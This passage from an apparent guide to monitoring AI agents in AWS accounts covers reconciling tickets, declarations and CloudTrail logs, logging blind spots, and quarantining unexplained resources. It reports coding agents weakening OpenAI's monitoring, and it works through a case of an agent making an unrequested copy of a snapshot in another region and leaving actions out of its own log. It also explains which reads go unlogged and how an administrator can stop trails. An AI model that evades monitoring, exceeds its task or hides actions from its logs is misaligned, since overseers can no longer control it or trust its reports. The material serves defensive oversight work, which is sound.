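Results from real incidents are also mixed. The reviewer did well in OpenAI's preliminary tests on the Hugging Face attack, described earlier. However, agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October, when the company already required the reviewer for all internal use of Codex. The reviewer's general instruction to block attempts to get round security measures was apparently not enough. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding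 agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

For the five rare powers, the company can let a second model reject requests but not approve them. The model would send back any request that is vague or doesn't match its ticket, and a person would decide on the rest. A wrong rejection would then cause some delay, and a bad request that the model missed would still need the approver's consent.

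## Checking what was created against what was asked for

Even with all the limits described so far, AWS will still allow some actions that nobody asked for. If the agent may take snapshots of test disks, it can take ten when the ticket is for one. To find this kind of misuse, the company has to compare what exists with what people requested. AWS can't make that comparison because the request went to the agent, not to AWS.

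### Three records

| Record | In the running example | Who writes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | A ticket asking for a backup | A member of staff | Details the agent had to choose |
| The declaration | The infrastructure-as-code file that describes the cluster | The team that runs the cluster | Anything created outside the file |
| The provider's log and inventory | CloudTrail's events, and AWS's lists of machines, disks and snapshots | AWS | The reason for each call, and most reading of data |

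The company should look for differences in both directions:

unexplained = created − (requested ∪ declared)

missing = (requested ∪ declared) − created

This check works only if staff control the ticket and approve the declaration. An agent that can edit either one can add an entry for whatever it has created.

The declaration can't be the only check. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Terraform, the leading infrastructure-as-code tool, detects changes to resources it manages but can't discover resources created another way. The provider's log includes both, because every tool ultimately calls the same management APIs. The inventory can't replace the log either, because a machine that someone deleted after an hour appears only in the log.

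The table omits the agent's own account of its work because that account can't be verified without other evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the agent makes only the backup one night, and on another night also makes a copy that it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both nights. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature authenticates the entries that exist and can't reveal a missing one.

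In *Hearsay*, a study of coding agents, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. SWE-agent omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs, even though nobody had tampered with them. The researchers then altered some records and checked both altered and clean ones against a ledger kept outside the agent's software. This caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. In a separate set of runs, a Claude model that read the records without the ledger caught 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Results from coding tasks in a sandbox are weak evidence of detection rates in a cloud account, but a record kept outside the agent's software should still help there, and AWS keeps one for management calls.

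### One backup and one unexpected copy

Suppose the agent still works in the shared account, where the company has not restricted regions. The ticket is for a backup of one test disk, and the declaration specifies nightly backups in Frankfurt only. The next morning there are two snapshots.

| | Snapshot in Frankfurt | Copy in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Requested | Not mentioned |
| Declaration | Matches the nightly backup | No backups outside Frankfurt |
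| CloudTrail | CreateSnapshot, by the agent's role | CopySnapshot, by the agent's role |
| Inventory | Present, with the project tag | Present, without a tag |
| Result | Explained | Unexplained |

A search limited to Frankfurt would miss the copy because the caller sends a copy request to the destination region. Without the tag, the inventory can't attribute the copy to a project. The AWS console includes details of the source in the copy's description by default, but a caller can write a different description. The request logged in CloudTrail is better evidence because it includes the source snapshot's ID, which staff can use to trace the snapshot to a disk.

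They should find that disk before asking why the agent made the copy. If it is the test disk, the agent may have added the copy as a precaution against a regional failure, and the company has a storage charge and an agent that exceeded its instructions. If it is a serving machine's disk, there is an extra copy of the weights in a region nobody monitors, and the company should treat this as a security incident whatever the agent's reason.

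### What CloudTrail records by default

CloudTrail records control-plane actions, known as management events, by default. It records most data-plane actions, known as data events, only if the owner turns on that logging and pays for it.

| Action | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|
| Launching a machine | Yes |
| Creating, copying or sharing a snapshot | Yes |
| Decrypting with a KMS key | Yes, unless the owner excludes key events |
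| Reading a snapshot's contents directly | No |
| Reading or writing a file in S3 | No |
| Running a Lambda function | No |

The snapshot rows come from AWS (2021). AWS added the option to log direct snapshot reads that year. AWS's *Logging data events* lists the other actions that are not logged by default. It also explains that owners can limit logging to particular resources, so the company can pay to log the weights bucket without logging every file in the account. The company should also log direct snapshot reads.

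Owners can exclude encryption-key events from their logs because there are so many of them, according to AWS's *Logging management events*. The company should keep them because they help show whether anyone opened an encrypted copy. Even with full logging, if the agent shares a snapshot and the recipient reads it directly, AWS doesn't send the data events for those reads to the owner's account.

A single unexplained copy disproves the claim that the agent created only what staff requested, but finding none supports the claim only if the log covers every region and every relevant action. With default logging settings, the company can't claim that the agent never read the weight file.

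Azure's Activity Log and Google Cloud's audit logs also record management calls. The owner has to check separately which data reads each one includes.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, every account has a history, which nobody can alter, of the past 90 days' management events in each region. To keep events longer or send them elsewhere, an owner creates a trail, which delivers them to an S3 bucket. An administrator can stop or delete the account's own trails, so an agent that became an administrator could too.

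The company should therefore create an organisation trail from the management account, or from an account it has delegated this work to. Member accounts can see this trail but can't change it, and by default they can't read its log files. The trail should cover all regions and deliver its logs to a bucket in a separate log account where the agent has no role. The first copy of management events is free apart from storage. CloudTrail can verify that nobody has changed a log file since delivery, though this doesn't prove that the log covers everything.

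The program that compares the three records should run in the log account too. If it ran in the agent's account, an agent with administrator rights could turn off the check without touching the log.

### Minutes for events, up to a day for costs

CloudTrail delivers an event about five minutes after the call on average, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. Cost data can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for unusual spending, checks that data about three times a day. AWS Budgets, which compares spending with a limit, typically updates every 8 to 12 hours.

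In November 2025, AWS improved the anomaly check by comparing rolling 24-hour periods instead of incomplete calendar days (AWS, 2025). That should produce faster alerts and fewer false ones, but the check still has to wait for cost data. It also needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a newly used service, so it can't catch an agent that has just started using one. The check doesn't cover third-party models sold through AWS Marketplace, including Claude on Bedrock, so the owner has to set a budget for those.

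The delay can cost a lot of money. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost nearly $1 million, or about $2,000 a minute. An alarm after five minutes would have sounded when the bill was about $10,000, while one after a day would have been too late to save any money. InfoQ advises owners to set up alerts on machine launches, model calls and new CloudFormation stacks before giving an agent its first credential.

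Cost alarms are still worth having as a backup to catch spending that no event rule covers. They do very little to protect the weights, because storing one extra snapshot barely changes the bill.

### Three weeks of unnoticed use at METR

Where heavy use is normal, heavy unauthorized use can go unnoticed for much longer than a day. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen one of its model API keys in March and used it for three weeks. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker, an outsider, accessed no sensitive information.

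A METR researcher was running agents on a personal EC2 machine through a web application written largely by AI. Visitors were supposed to sign in with Google, but a flaw silently disabled the sign-in and left the application open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and set up lasting access to the machine.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

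- Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors, including false warnings about rate limits.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit a rate limit.
- The credits were free, so no bill imposed a natural ceiling, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Staff discovered the theft when they recognised that the increase in use didn't match any evaluation. Routinely comparing use with tasks might have revealed it weeks earlier.

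An AI developer's training account has the same weakness, because a new run can multiply GPU use overnight. An alarm set above the largest normal run would miss most misuse, and a lower one would go off at every new run. The owner should instead subtract planned GPU use from the total. If scheduled runs explain 900 GPU-hours on a day when the account used 1,000, someone should find out what used the other 100, even if 1,000 is a normal total.

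Giving each run its own key or role with an end date makes the comparison easier, because any use after that date is suspicious, however small. Free credits also need a cap where the provider offers one. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible and reduced the number of meaningless alarms. Comparing totals would not reveal misuse inside a planned run, such as the mining during ROME's training.

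### False alarms

Differences between the declaration and the inventory are common and mostly innocent. *RIVA* (2026) attributes them to manual fixes, automatic scaling, emergency changes and faults during creation. Yang and colleagues, who interviewed staff at a large cloud provider, add performance tuning and temporary debugging tools. If the company's account creates 300 resources a day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will get about 90 false alarms a month and may well stop reading the alarms before a real one arrives.

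The company can avoid many of these alarms by declaring ranges as well as single resources. For example, it can declare a scaling group of at most 12 machines from one fixed template, and the check will flag a thirteenth. Staff who make an emergency change can declare it afterwards, with an end date. Events can arrive late or out of order, so the check should wait before reporting a backup as missing.

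Updating the declaration automatically would hide misuse. Yang and colleagues built an AI system, NSync, that rewrites the declaration to match changes made outside it. It succeeded on the first attempt in 80% of 372 test scenarios. It is designed to keep every change, and the researchers leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. If the company ran NSync without review, the copy in Ireland would become part of the declaration and the check would accept it from then on. NSync also ignores resources that someone created and then deleted, which is sensible for maintaining a file but unsafe when looking for misuse.

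Anomaly detection doesn't require a declaration. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the GuardDuty threat-detection service learns what is normal for an account and flags unusual calls, including ones that copy data or stop logging. It groups expected behaviour by frequency, from daily or weekly down to less than once a month. This suits a role that rarely takes snapshots, but the factors AWS mentions are the user, the location and the type of call, not the source disk. The company therefore still needs its own rule for snapshots of serving machines' disks.

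### Alert, quarantine or delete

| Response | When it fits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | An unexplained change to a machine that serves customers | Staff time |
| Quarantine | A new machine or snapshot that no record explains | A test or backup waits until someone releases the resource |
| Delete | A resource that staff have examined and don't need | A lost backup, or lost evidence |

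An alert alone leaves the resource usable until somebody acts. After the July 2026 alert, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. For the test cluster, the company should quarantine new resources automatically. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS* explains that AWS sends events about disks and snapshots to a service that can start a program in response.

To quarantine a machine, the program cuts off its network access, removes its role's permissions, and then stops it without deleting the disk. METR did much the same when it stopped the compromised machine and saved an image of it for investigators. To quarantine a snapshot, the program blocks everyone except the investigators from copying it, sharing it or making a disk from it. The agent must not be able to lift these restrictions.

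If the agent has shared a snapshot with an unapproved account, the program should withdraw the share immediately. Staff can then follow the steps in detection.fyi's *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public*, which include looking for other snapshots and disk images shared around the same time.

Quarantine can also do harm. An engineer might launch an extra serving machine by hand during an outage, and automatically isolating it would prolong the outage. The suggested response in the table for customer-facing machines is therefore only an alert, which should go to someone on call.

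Automatic deletion is riskier still. If somebody accidentally removed the backup plan from the declaration, the program would treat all the real backups as unexplained and delete them.

In the worked case, the program would quarantine the copy in Ireland within minutes, and staff would trace its source in the morning. If it came from the test disk, they could delete it and restrict the agent to Frankfurt. If it came from a serving machine, they should keep it until investigators have checked who shared or opened it. They should then delete it, because even a quarantined snapshot is another copy of the weights to protect.
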